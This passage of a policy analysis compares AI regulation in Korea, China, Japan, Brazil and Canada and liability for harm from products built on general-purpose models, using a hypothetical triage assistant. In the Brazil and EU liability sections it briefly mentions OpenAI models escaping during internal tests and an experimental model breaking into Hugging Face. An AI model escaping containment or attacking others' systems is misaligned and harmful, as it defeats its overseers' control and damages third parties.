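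Park mainly criticises the ministry's reading for protecting the wrong people. If a company sells hiring software to an employer, the ministry regards the employer as the "user" to be protected. The job applicant is an "affected person", whom the act protects only through an impact assessment that companies must "endeavour" to carry out. Similarly, the ministry's reading would protect the clinic, although the patient suffers if the advice is wrong. Park is not neutral, having chaired the group whose draft became a prototype for the government's plan to amend the act. But the criticism follows from the definitions, and a clinic that buys software is better able than a patient to protect itself by contract.

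### A representative, a small fine and a year's grace

Many of the companies that might fall under Article 32 are foreign, so the act requires larger ones without an address in Korea to appoint a representative there. According to Park, a company must do so if it meets any of four conditions:

- total turnover of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year;
- turnover from AI of at least 10 billion won;
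- an average of at least a million users in Korea in the last quarter of the year;
- an earlier fine under the act.

The representative submits the results of the safety work to the ministry. If the representative breaks the rules, the law treats the violation as the foreign company's own, so the company cannot pass its liability to a local agent with no assets.

A company can be fined up to 30 million won, or about 20,000 dollars, for failing to tell users that a product runs on generative or high-impact AI, failing to appoint a representative, or disobeying an order from the ministry. A company that neglects its duties under Article 32 first receives an order and is fined only if it ignores that order. For a company whose turnover is just high enough to require a representative, the maximum fine is 0.003 per cent of turnover, compared with 3 per cent in the EU. The ministry's power to order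 a company to stop an unlawful practice is therefore a more serious threat than the fine.

The ministry has made little use of either so far. It promised a grace period of at least a year, ending on 22 January 2027 at the earliest, during which it would not impose fines and would investigate only serious matters, such as deaths or human rights abuses. Lee points out in the column by 정 that the government suspended the sanctions but not the duties, and Eichen adds that the ministry can still issue corrective orders.

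### Has Article 32 caught any model?

By early December 2026, no company was publicly known to have come under Article 32. Park, writing in the spring, found that no Korean model had reached 10^26 FLOP and that only a few American ones were thought to have. Epoch AI, an outside research group, estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. A model above 10^26 FLOP must still meet the other two conditions to come under Article 32.

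A developer whose model exceeds 10^26 FLOP could still dispute the other conditions by denying that the model is state of the art, especially once a newer model has replaced it, or that its risks are broad and serious. The developer makes this assessment first, and the three months for filing run from its own determination. By contrast, the EU's duty to notify the Commission gives the regulator a chance to disagree.

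A model that only its developer uses may fall outside Korea's AI Basic Act altogether. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports that the lawyer Kang Ji-won raised a similar problem at a seminar in November. A bank that builds its own AI to assess loans could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and is therefore not an AI business operator. Kang did not say that this argument was right, and asked for the law to be clarified. The act defines a developer as someone who develops *and provides* AI, so a company could make the same argument about a powerful model that only its own staff use.

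At the same seminar, Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, said that the act does too little to divide responsibility between developers and the companies that run services. Jeong gave the example of a model that worked properly when the developer supplied it but became faulty after an update. Jeong also warned against adding rules before anyone has estimated their costs and benefits.

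Companies have mostly asked about other parts of the law. Of 461 online enquiries to the ministry's support desk by September, 212 concerned the duty to tell people about AI and label its output, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. This is as one would expect, since the labelling rules apply to thousands of companies and the safety rules to few or none.

Critics of the Korean law disagree about whether this is a failure. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025) quotes civil society groups that called the draft decree "virtually non-existent" as regulation, while industry feared that it would harm competitiveness. ITIF, an American think tank, objects in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) to "blunt regulatory triggers" that could misdirect oversight. Both complaints have some merit. A rule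 for catastrophic risks should apply to few models, but the ministry has no power to designate a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold.

안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counts nine bills to amend Korea's AI Basic Act in about six weeks. One, introduced in August 2026 by the opposition politician Kim Sung-won and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage models that pose serious risks to national security or public safety. Its sponsors say that current law lacks a proper safety regime for high-risk models, which suggests that they expect little from Article 32. Another bill, from Ahn Cheol-soo, would split labelling between developers, who would add machine-readable marks, and service providers, who would add visible labels.

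### China regulates the service, and reaches the developer through it

China has no general AI law. Park instead lists narrower rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-generated content. The most important for model providers are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. Seven government bodies issued them in July 2023, and they took effect that August.

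The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, regardless of compute thresholds or whether the model is general-purpose. A company that trains a language model and offers it as a chatbot is a provider. So is one that offers it through an API, because the definition expressly includes programming interfaces. The model developer is therefore covered even if another firm's name is on the product.

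Article 7 requires providers to use training data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, obtain consent for personal information where the law requires it, and take steps to make the training data more accurate and diverse. Article 8 adds rules for data labeling, including training for labelers and spot checks of their work.

A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Regulators have interpreted this broadly, so it covers most public chatbots. In practice, a company files its model with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and cannot launch it until the office accepts the filing. This makes the requirement much like a licence, although it is termed a filing in the Measures.

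China's tests are unusually specific. A technical document issued by its cybersecurity standards committee in February 2024 lists 31 risks and calls for at least 2,000 test questions covering them. The provider draws 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Providers must reject any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or harmful.

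Many of the 31 risks are political, such as undermining state power and national unity, and the Measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". Others, such as discrimination, leaks of trade secrets and breaches of privacy, would be familiar in any country. The document also lists medical information as a use that requires accurate and reliable answers. But a model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, and a general set of questions might not include any about patients who mention chest pain late in a conversation.

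In China, a provider's duties continue after launch. If it discovers illegal content, it must stop generating it, correct the model (for instance by further training) and report to the authorities. During an inspection, it must explain the source, scale and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works. These inspection powers resemble the EU's power to request information, although the Chinese regulator can see much of the material before launch.

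### A model's name on the product

Firms that build on a model already on file follow a simpler procedure. A triage firm that called such a model through an API would normally register its product with the local CAC office instead of repeating the full filing. It would also have to display the name and filing number of the model it used.

No other law in this comparison has quite the same requirement, and complying with it costs the firm almost nothing. A regulator that received complaints about several products could see at once whether they used the same model. Patients could look it up too, though they would learn little about the model's faults from its name.

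The filing does not help the triage firm much, because the model developer gives its test results and information about its data to the authorities, and the Measures give downstream firms no general right to see them. If the firm downloaded an open-weight model, fine-tuned it and offered it to the public, it would become the provider and have to answer for the model's lawful origin, which is difficult when the firm has never seen the data the original model was trained on.

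### Where the Chinese duties stop

Article 2 of the Measures exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally, or offer it only abroad, without a filing. Publishing a model's weights is harder to classify, because a downloadable file is not obviously a service.

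Regulators worried mainly about what the public would read and see, so they attached the Measures' duties to publication and left out internal models. That makes sense for this purpose, but much less sense for preventing theft of the weights, loss of control or a model breaking into other companies' computers during a test.

Filing before launch has an advantage over the American and Korean approaches because the state learns about a model before the public uses it. But a regulator that can hold back a model for giving dangerous medical advice can also hold it back for answering honestly about politics, and the company has little chance to object. Another country could require developers to file safety tests and data summaries without giving officials any power over lawful opinions.

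China may soon have a broader law. ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* reported that China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Earlier in the year, Park thought it unlikely that China would adopt the comprehensive law that a group of scholars proposed in 2024. The announcement makes some kind of national law more likely, but does not settle whether the law would bind developers before they offer anything to the public. A standard for the whole life cycle would suggest that it might, since that includes training and internal testing.

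### Japan asks, and can make the answer public

Japan's Parliament passed its Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology in May 2025. Park describes it as a "soft law" approach that relies on government guidance and cooperation. The act set up a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and required the government to write a national AI plan. The act contains no risk classes, compute threshold or separate category for general-purpose models.

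Article 7 requires companies that develop or use AI to cooperate with government measures. Article 13 directs the government to prepare guidelines in line with international norms, and Article 16 directs it to study cases in which improper use of AI has infringed people's rights. Based on its findings, the government can give companies guidance and advice, and provide information to them and the public.

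Officials could therefore ask a model provider how it tests its model for medical errors, what data it used, or what it plans to do about a known fault. A provider that refused would fail in its duty to cooperate, but the act sets no fine for this and gives officials no power to search its offices, seize documents or take its model off the market. They could tell the public what they had learned and that the provider had refused to help. They could also use other laws, such as those on copyright, personal data or medical devices, where they applied.

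Two early cases illustrate Japan's approach. In October 2025, the government asked OpenAI to avoid infringing copyright after users of its video generator Sora 2 produced clips resembling well-known anime characters. In January 2026, it pressed X for improvements after the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people. The responsible minister said legal measures were possible if the company did not act. Any such measures would require another statute or a new one.

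Japan's approach is quick and lets officials ask about risks that legislators did not foresee. It also spares small developers paperwork. The government's requests have some force because Japan is a large market, and many companies there would hesitate to buy from a supplier that the government had publicly criticised.

This approach works least well when a company has a strong reason to withhold information. A provider that knew its model often misjudged emergencies might prefer a vague reply to an honest one, and officials could not compel it to produce the tests. Officials also might not know what to ask for, because the act does not require providers to report incidents or keep technical documentation. The triage firm has no right to information from the model provider and would have to rely on its contract and on whatever the provider chooses to publish under the guidelines.

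### Brazil would regulate general-purpose systems directly

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 is closer to the European approach. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in May 2023, and the Senate approved an amended version in December 2024. Most of the bill concerns high-risk uses and the rights of people affected by them, but it also has a section on general-purpose and generative AI.

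Brazil's bill defines a general-purpose system as one based on a model trained on large-scale data that can perform many different tasks, including ones its developer did not specifically design it for, and that others can build into their own systems. It defines systemic risk as potential harm from such a system that significantly affects individual and social rights. This test is looser than the EU's because it contains no compute threshold and is not limited to the most advanced models. A widely used model could therefore pose systemic risk in Brazil even if it is not especially capable, but its developer would find it harder to know in advance whether it meets the test.

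Every developer of a general-purpose or generative system would have to document it and make a preliminary assessment of its risks, including whether it might pose systemic risk. If it did, the developer would have further duties before releasing it commercially:

- describe the model and document the tests used to find and manage foreseeable risks;
- record the risks that remain, and the environmental and social effects;
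- use only data that it collected and handled lawfully, and publish a summary of the training data;
- write technical documents and instructions that downstream companies can understand.

Another provision would be particularly useful to firms like the one in the triage example. It would require a developer that supplies a model for others to build on, for instance through an API, to cooperate with them for as long as it provides the service, so that they can reduce risks and respect people's rights. If the firm found that the model overlooked chest pain, it could ask the developer for help under the law as well as under its contract. The bill does not specify what cooperation includes, so a regulator would have to decide whether it covers test results and notice of updates.

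The bill leaves several such matters to the regulator, which could also simplify or waive the duties according to the risk. Companies would have to report serious incidents to the regulator. Fines could reach 50 million reais per violation, but a private company's fine could not exceed 2 per cent of its group's turnover in Brazil. Because only Brazilian turnover counts, a foreign developer with few local sales could face a small fine even if hundreds of Brazilian products used its model.

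Research, development and testing done before a system reaches the market would be exempt. As in the EU, this could exempt internal models and tests like those in which OpenAI's models escaped. The drafters could have kept most of the exemption's benefit by limiting it to work that stays in a controlled environment and affects nobody outside.

### Why the Brazilian bill has stalled

The bill went to the Chamber of Deputies in 2025, and Park reports that it was still under review there in 2026. Several disputes have slowed it.

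Copyright is the most divisive issue in Brazil's AI bill. The Senate's text would let rightsholders refuse the use of their works for training and receive payment when companies use them commercially. Musicians, writers and publishers want to keep these rights. Technology companies say the rights would make training in Brazil too expensive and that developers would train their models elsewhere. A duty to publish a summary of training data might have passed more easily by itself, but it is linked to the payment right because authors cannot ask to be paid for a work if they do not know that a company used it.

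Deputies also disagree about who should lead regulation. The Senate's text has the data protection authority coordinate a national system of regulators. Under Brazil's constitution, only the president can propose laws on how federal agencies are organised, so a court might strike down a structure that senators created. In December 2025 the government sent Congress a separate bill to fix this, which should make the law safer from challenge but gave deputies a second text to negotiate.

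Industry groups have argued that the bill copies Europe while Europe is postponing some of its own rules, and that Brazilian start-ups would bear the cost. The general election of October 2026 left little time for a long, technical bill on which well-organised groups disagree. The section on general-purpose systems has been less disputed than copyright, but it cannot become law until deputies settle the rest of the bill.

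### Canada's late amendment

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) had a similar problem. The government introduced it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also proposed rewriting the country's privacy law. AIDA focused on "high-impact systems" and left most of the details to later regulations. Park notes that it strongly influenced Korea's law, including the term "high-impact AI".

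OpenAI released ChatGPT five months later. In November 2023 the responsible minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent a parliamentary committee amendments that would have created separate duties for general-purpose systems. Before making such a system available, a company would have had to assess the harm it could cause, take steps to reduce the risks and test whether those steps worked. The company would also have had to describe the system's abilities and limitations in plain language, which would have given the triage firm at least part of the information it needed.

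The amendments were a reasonable response to a gap in the bill, and the European Parliament had made a similar change that June. But Canadian legislators received them after hearings on the original text had begun, and many civil society groups were already complaining that the government had consulted too little. Bill C-27 was still in committee when Parliament's session ended on 6 January 2025, so it lapsed, and AIDA failed along with the privacy reform it was tied to.

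### Who owes what to whom

| Country and status | Who has the duty | What they must do | Who receives the information or help | If they do not comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, in force | Developer of a very large model that meets all three conditions | Manage risks, respond to incidents and report on both | Science ministry | Order from the ministry, then a fine of up to 30 million won; no routine fines before 22 January 2027 |
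| Korea, in force | Developer of a high-impact system, including a firm that builds one on a general-purpose model | Manage risks, document the system and its data, allow human control | Companies that provide the service; science ministry on request | As above |
| China, in force | Anyone who offers generative AI to the public, including through an API | Follow training-data rules, assess security, file before launch, correct illegal output | Internet regulator | Warning, order to correct, suspension of the service, or penalties under other laws |
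| China, in practice | Firm whose product calls a model already on file | Register the product and display the model's name and number | Internet regulator and the public | As above |
| Japan, in force | Companies that develop or use AI | Cooperate with government measures | Government | No penalty in the act; possible publicity or action under other laws |
| Brazil, bill | Developer of a general-purpose or generative system | Document it and assess its risks; if they are systemic, test it and summarise its training data | Regulator, downstream companies and, for the summary, the public | Fine of up to 50 million reais per violation, within 2 per cent of Brazilian turnover |
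| Brazil, bill | Developer that supplies a model for others to build on | Cooperate in reducing risks while the service lasts | Downstream companies | As above |
| Canada, lapsed | Company making a general-purpose system available | Assess and reduce risks, test the measures, describe abilities and limitations | Mainly downstream companies and users | Never took effect |

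## Who is liable when a product built on someone else's model causes harm?

Regulators' fines punish a company but do not go to the people it harmed. Brando Benifei makes this criticism of the EU's AI Act, as Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. People who want compensation usually have to sue, and a claim against a company they have no contract with normally falls under what English-speaking lawyers call tort law.

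Suppose a patient tells the clinic's AI triage assistant that she feels sick and, several questions later, mentions a tight chest. The assistant advises her to stay at home, and that night she has a heart attack that leaves her unable to work. The clinic blames the small firm that sold it the assistant, and the firm blames the underlying model. The model provider replies that its terms forbid clinical use and that the firm designed the product.

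### Carelessness or a defect

Under fault liability, the patient must prove that she suffered damage, that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the damage. Under product liability, she must prove that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless.

The difference matters if the firm did what careful competitors do. Suppose it tested the assistant on 2,000 completed medical records and found few errors. A court might consider that testing reasonable and reject her fault claim, even if the assistant regularly missed symptoms that patients mention late, but her product claim could still succeed.

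Either way, she has to prove causation by showing that she would have gone to hospital if the assistant had told her to, and that earlier treatment would have prevented at least some of the damage. Under fault liability, she also has to link the damage to a particular company's carelessness, such as a test the provider skipped, but she knows nothing about how the provider tests its models.

### The patient's claim under the new EU rules

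The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The old rules still apply to earlier products, but a software update that substantially modifies a product can bring it under the new rules.

The directive counts software as a product, even when customers use it over the internet, but it does not count information as one. The firm might therefore argue that its assistant only gave advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old rules, that a dangerous mistake in a newspaper's health column did not make the newspaper a defective product. The patient seems to have the better argument, because the directive's preamble expressly includes AI systems, and the assistant produced its answer by processing her symptoms. No court has yet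 decided this under the new rules.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect. If its purpose is to prevent harm, as with a smoke alarm, a court considers whether it failed to do so. That helps the patient, since a triage assistant exists partly to catch emergencies. A warning that the assistant makes mistakes would not alone make an unsafe product safe. But the directive sets no acceptable error rate, so a firm whose assistant missed fewer heart attacks than nurses do could argue that one wrong answer does not prove a defect.

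| Party | Why it might be liable | Its best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Small firm | It made the assistant, and it answers for the components it chose, including the model | The assistant is as safe as the public has a right to expect |
| Model provider | It made a defective component that caused the assistant to be defective | The defect came from the assistant's design or the firm's instructions |
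| Clinic | It was careless under national law, or it put its own name on the assistant and so presented itself as the manufacturer | It used the assistant as the firm instructed |

The directive does not mention general-purpose models, but it treats a digital service as a component if the product needs that service to work. A model that the firm accesses through an API should therefore qualify.

The provider's defence could be strong if, for example, the firm that built the product had instructed the model to keep its answers short and avoid alarming people. Hacker and Holweg argue that a provider should generally not be liable for risks that arise only from how someone else uses its model, unless it failed to warn about limitations it knew of. Testing the base model separately, as they propose, would help a court decide which company caused the fault.

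If the provider updated the model after the assistant's launch and the update caused the defect, neither company could avoid liability simply by pointing out that the product was safe when the firm first sold it, because both remain responsible for software within their control.

If the provider is based outside the EU, the patient can also claim from its authorised representative in the EU. The representative that the AI Act requires such providers to appoint seems to fit the directive's definition, which could make the role much riskier. But if a non-profit released the model as free and open-source software outside any commercial activity, the directive exempts the non-profit, and only the firm is liable for the model's defects.

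### Getting hold of the evidence

The patient has little evidence beyond a transcript of her conversation. If she has enough to make her claim plausible, Article 9 requires the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, within what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets by limiting who may read the documents or attend the hearing.

This gives her a reason to sue the model provider as well as the firm. Article 9 applies only to the parties to the case, and the firm cannot hand over test results it never received. If she sues only the firm, she may have to rely on national rules about evidence from third parties.

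Under the directive, courts must also presume some facts unless the defendant disproves them. A court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as required, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the claimant establishes a defect and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.

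The most useful presumption for AI cases applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The patient then has to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, without explaining how the model works. If an expert repeated her conversation 50 times with small changes in wording and the assistant missed the chest pain in 20 of them, that would be good evidence of a likely defect. The expert would have to be able to test the same version that the patient used.

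A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Courts must consider the most advanced accessible knowledge, not what the company knew. Researchers have published tests showing that models overlook evidence in triage conversations, so this defence would be hard to use here.

### Which countries have adopted the directive

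Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Until a country does so, the patient generally cannot rely on it directly against a private company. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve others had prepared drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress.

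Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were the furthest along of the twelve. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed the government's bill on 19 November, but the proposed starting date is 1 January 2027, about three weeks after the deadline (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

The outcome of a claim could also depend on the country. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025) reports that Finland's draft omits the defence for undiscoverable defects, which most of the other published texts keep. Finland and Sweden also propose easier tests for the presumption about technical complexity, and Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows this.

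### The AI Liability Directive that the EU dropped

The Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss, so a job applicant rejected by biased software must rely on other laws, which often require proof of fault. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive to make fault easier to prove.

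The AI Liability Directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, even before a claimant sued. It would also have created a presumption of causality. If the claimant proved that a company had broken a duty meant to prevent the harm, and the breach had probably influenced the system's output, the company would have had to prove that it had not. The claimant would still have had to show that the output led to the harm.

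The proposal had serious weaknesses. It left each country to define fault, and Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) criticises its exclusion of cases where a person made the final decision and the AI only advised. A clinic could have used that exclusion if a nurse had relied on the assistant. The proposal also did little about model providers, because its disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems. A 2024 study requested by a European Parliament committee recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

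In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement", and it formally withdrew it that October. The announcement came shortly after the US vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European regulation in a speech in Paris. According to a Verfassungsblog post, American opposition may have had some influence, but the proposal's prospects were already poor. National governments were reluctant, and Parliament's consumer protection committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary.

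The incidents of summer 2026 revived the argument over liability. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament that October, in which Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. That is a reasonable answer about preventing harm, but the Act contains no general right to compensation.

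The Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability law that covers testing and development as well as finished products. The Hugging Face break-in, an attack by someone else's experimental model, shows why this could matter. The Product Liability Directive compensates only individuals and does not cover damage to property used only for work. It also exempts a manufacturer that never put its product on the market or into service. Hugging Face would therefore have to rely on national law, and probably prove fault, to recover its costs.

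### American courts and the model's maker

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois do not give an injured person the right to sue a developer for violating them. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California's legislators dropped liability provisions from SB 53 and that the bill became weaker after the technology industry lobbied. An injured person would have to use ordinary tort law, which differs by state but generally allows claims for both negligence and defective products.

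In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida partly rejected an argument American companies often make, that a chatbot is a service or a form of speech, not a product. In that case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia had sued the maker of a companion chatbot, along with Google, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also let Garcia pursue claims against Google as the alleged maker of a component of the app.

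The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case shows only that such claims can survive an early challenge. Google was also much closer to Character Technologies, whose founders had worked on language models at Google, than an API supplier normally is to its customers. The triage patient could still take the same approach and argue that the assistant's design is at fault, for instance because it gives advice before asking about chest pain. That claim would be stronger than arguing only that its answer was wrong.

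In May 2025, OpenAI won a defamation case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in a Georgia court. Walters, a radio host, had sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. The judge noted that OpenAI had warned users about errors, that Walters had not shown the company was careless, and that the journalist had not believed the claim. A patient injured by following bad advice would have a stronger case, but warnings can help a defendant when the question is whether it took reasonable care.

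Since January 2026, a company sued in California over harm involving an AI system it developed, modified or used cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that someone else was at fault or that it could not have foreseen the harm.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft before Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This rule would fit Hugging Face's case, since the company had no part in OpenAI's tests. The patient's case is less clear, because a court would have to decide whether bad advice counts as an action and whether someone who used the product herself is a third party. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a similar rule, but only for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

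### How contracts move the cost

Under the Product Liability Directive, companies cannot use a contract to reduce what they owe an injured person, but contracts between companies can largely decide which of them ultimately pays.

Suppose a court awards the patient 500,000 euros and holds the firm and the model provider jointly liable. She can collect the full amount from either company. If the firm has only 100,000 euros, it makes sense for her to collect from the provider, which can then claim a share from the firm. If the firm's share is 60 per cent, it owes the provider 300,000 euros but can pay only 100,000, so the provider bears 400,000. If each company had owed only its own share, the patient would have received 300,000 euros, with 100,000 from the firm and 200,000 from the provider. Joint liability moves the risk that the firm cannot pay from the patient to the provider.

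Suppose the firm has insurance and pays her in full. It would normally claim the provider's 40 per cent, or 200,000 euros. But standard terms for business customers often limit a supplier's liability to the fees paid in the past year. If the firm paid 20,000 euros in fees, that is all it could recover. The terms may also include an indemnity, a promise by the firm to cover any claim against the provider that arises from the firm's product. If the patient had collected from the provider instead, the provider could then try to recover the whole 500,000 euros from the firm.

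The directive does little about this imbalance. It lets a small company that makes a software component agree with its customer that the customer will not seek repayment from it, but in the triage example the component's maker is large and the customer is small. A country could forbid model providers from passing the cost of their own models' defects on to small customers, though providers might respond by raising prices or refusing to supply models for health products.

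A usage policy that bans clinical use does not bind the patient, who never agreed to it. Courts must also consider foreseeable misuse when they decide whether a product is defective, and a provider that knows people constantly ask its model about symptoms cannot easily call medical use unforeseeable. The provider can rely on the ban more easily against the firm, which accepted the terms and built a medical product anyway.

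Companies that offer their own chatbots also use their terms to contest liability. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed. OpenAI denies responsibility. In its response that November, it cited terms that require under-18s to have a parent's consent and tell users not to rely on the chatbot as their only source of truth.

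### What mandatory documentation could prove

A court can order a company to disclose a test result only if the result exists. Duties to keep records therefore help injured people even when the public never sees the records.

Suppose a March test in the provider's file shows that the model overlooks symptoms mentioned late in a conversation, and the firm launched its assistant in June without knowing about the test. The test would help the patient prove a defect, and it would weaken the provider's argument that the firm's design was to blame. In a fault claim, it could also show that the provider was careless. If the provider had sent the result to the firm in April, the patient would have a much stronger case against the firm.

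The Code's standard form has no field for test results, which makes the EU's documentation duties less useful to the patient. A missing document also may not trigger the presumption of a defect, because the broken rule must be a safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Lawmakers could settle the point by stating that a provider's duty to report known failures exists partly to protect the people who use products built on its model.

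A rule that requires specific tests and records makes it harder for a company to protect itself by not looking for faults, because a missing test becomes evidence against it. The law firm Reed Smith already advises companies to locate their testing and safety records and to make sure their contracts give them access to the information they would need to defend a claim.

### When should the model provider pay?

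Economists generally favour placing liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. For a defect in the model, that is usually the provider. Suppose a fault causes 4 million euros of harm a year across 300 health products, and the provider could correct it for 1 million. Each firm's average share of the harm is about 13,000 euros, which may be too little to justify an expensive search for the cause. If the provider had to pay for the harm, it would save money by correcting the fault.

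The main argument against provider liability is that a provider cannot foresee everything its customers will do with its model. If it had to pay for every harmful product they built, it might forbid all medical uses, raise prices for everyone or stop publishing its models' weights. Small firms building on the model might also take less care if they expected the provider to pay.

The case for provider liability is strongest when the fault appears in ordinary use of the model, the provider knew about it or could have found it with a standard test, and the provider runs the model on its own computers. It is also strong when a provider changes a model without telling its customers. But if the firm that built the product removed a nurse's check, ignored a specific warning or introduced the fault through its own fine-tuning, it could have prevented the injury more easily than the provider.

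Liability is harder to assign for open-weight models, because the provider can test a model before release but cannot repair the copies afterwards. It makes sense to hold a commercial provider responsible for faults it could have found before release, and the firm that built the product responsible for failing to install a correction the provider has published.

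## What can a country without a leading AI company write into its own law?

Most countries rely on general-purpose models trained by foreign companies. If such a country puts duties on those companies, its small regulator has to enforce them against providers that may have no staff or money there. A provider that dislikes the rules can also keep its model out of the country, which would hurt the local firms and hospitals that use it.

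### Leverage over a company abroad

Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer call countries without a leading AI company "deployer states" in *Global AI Governance—Part 1*. A small state can pass a law that applies to foreign companies, but it usually cannot reach the people responsible or the company's assets. It can easily reach a clinic that uses a triage assistant and the local firm that built the assistant.

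*Global AI Governance—Part 2* argues that these local businesses give the state some influence over the provider. A firm that builds on a model wants to know the model's faults and share liability for them with the provider, so it has reason to support duties on the provider and report breaches. This works best where many firms compete. If one telephone company resold a foreign model to nearly everyone, it would have more reason to protect its supplier.

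Governments are also large customers. A health ministry that buys a triage service for 40 hospitals can use the contract to require the provider to share test results and give notice of changes, without any new AI law. A provider that refuses could lose the business to a rival. But private clinics benefit only if the provider gives every customer the same information.

The more a country's market is worth to providers, the more the country can demand in return for access. Suppose a provider makes a profit of 6 million dollars a year there. If the rules cost it 200,000 dollars a year, mostly for copying documents it already has, it would still have good reason to stay. If the country demanded its own tests and audits at a cost of 7 million, the provider would lose money by staying. In a country where it makes a profit of only 150,000 dollars, even the cheaper rules would cause a loss. A company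 might still accept a loss to keep out a rival, or leave a profitable market to discourage other countries from copying the rules. But a country with a small market is much less likely to drive providers away if it asks for existing documents rather than new ones.

### Products that companies delayed or withheld

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of them in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK, relative to the United States. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of these 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power.

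Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, reports on a study of delayed model releases in Europe. The researchers found that data protection law was the main regulatory cause, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. This is encouraging for a country considering disclosure duties, but the Act's duties on models had applied for only ten months of the study period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. One of the researchers, John Lidiard, wants policymakers to take release delays into account when they design AI rules.

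A delayed launch matters less when developers can still use the model through its API. Anthropic launched its Claude 3 Opus web app in the EU 71 days late, when the model ranked as the most capable available. But European developers had API access from the start, so the delay would not have affected a firm building a triage assistant.

Two product delays in 2026 also had little to do with disclosure about models. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) attributes the delay of Siri AI to the Digital Markets Act, a competition law under which Apple must let rival assistants work with its devices. Apple offered to provide this access gradually over 18 months, and the European Commission refused. According to Techopedia, the Commission blames Apple for not producing a compliant plan. Apple still planned to offer Siri AI to Europeans on Mac computers, which suggests that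 the AI Act was not the obstacle.

The other product was Dots, OpenAI's personal agents. Le Recul's *OpenAI lance les dots, des agents qui travaillent sans vous* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched them on 29 September but excluded individual Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Customers with Business Premium accounts had access everywhere. The AI Act does not apply in the UK or Switzerland, so it cannot fully explain the exclusion. British subscribers got access on 2 December, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI rolls out AI assistant dots in UK* (2026). Meta's personal agent reached the EU the same month, according to the company's *Meet Muse* (2026).

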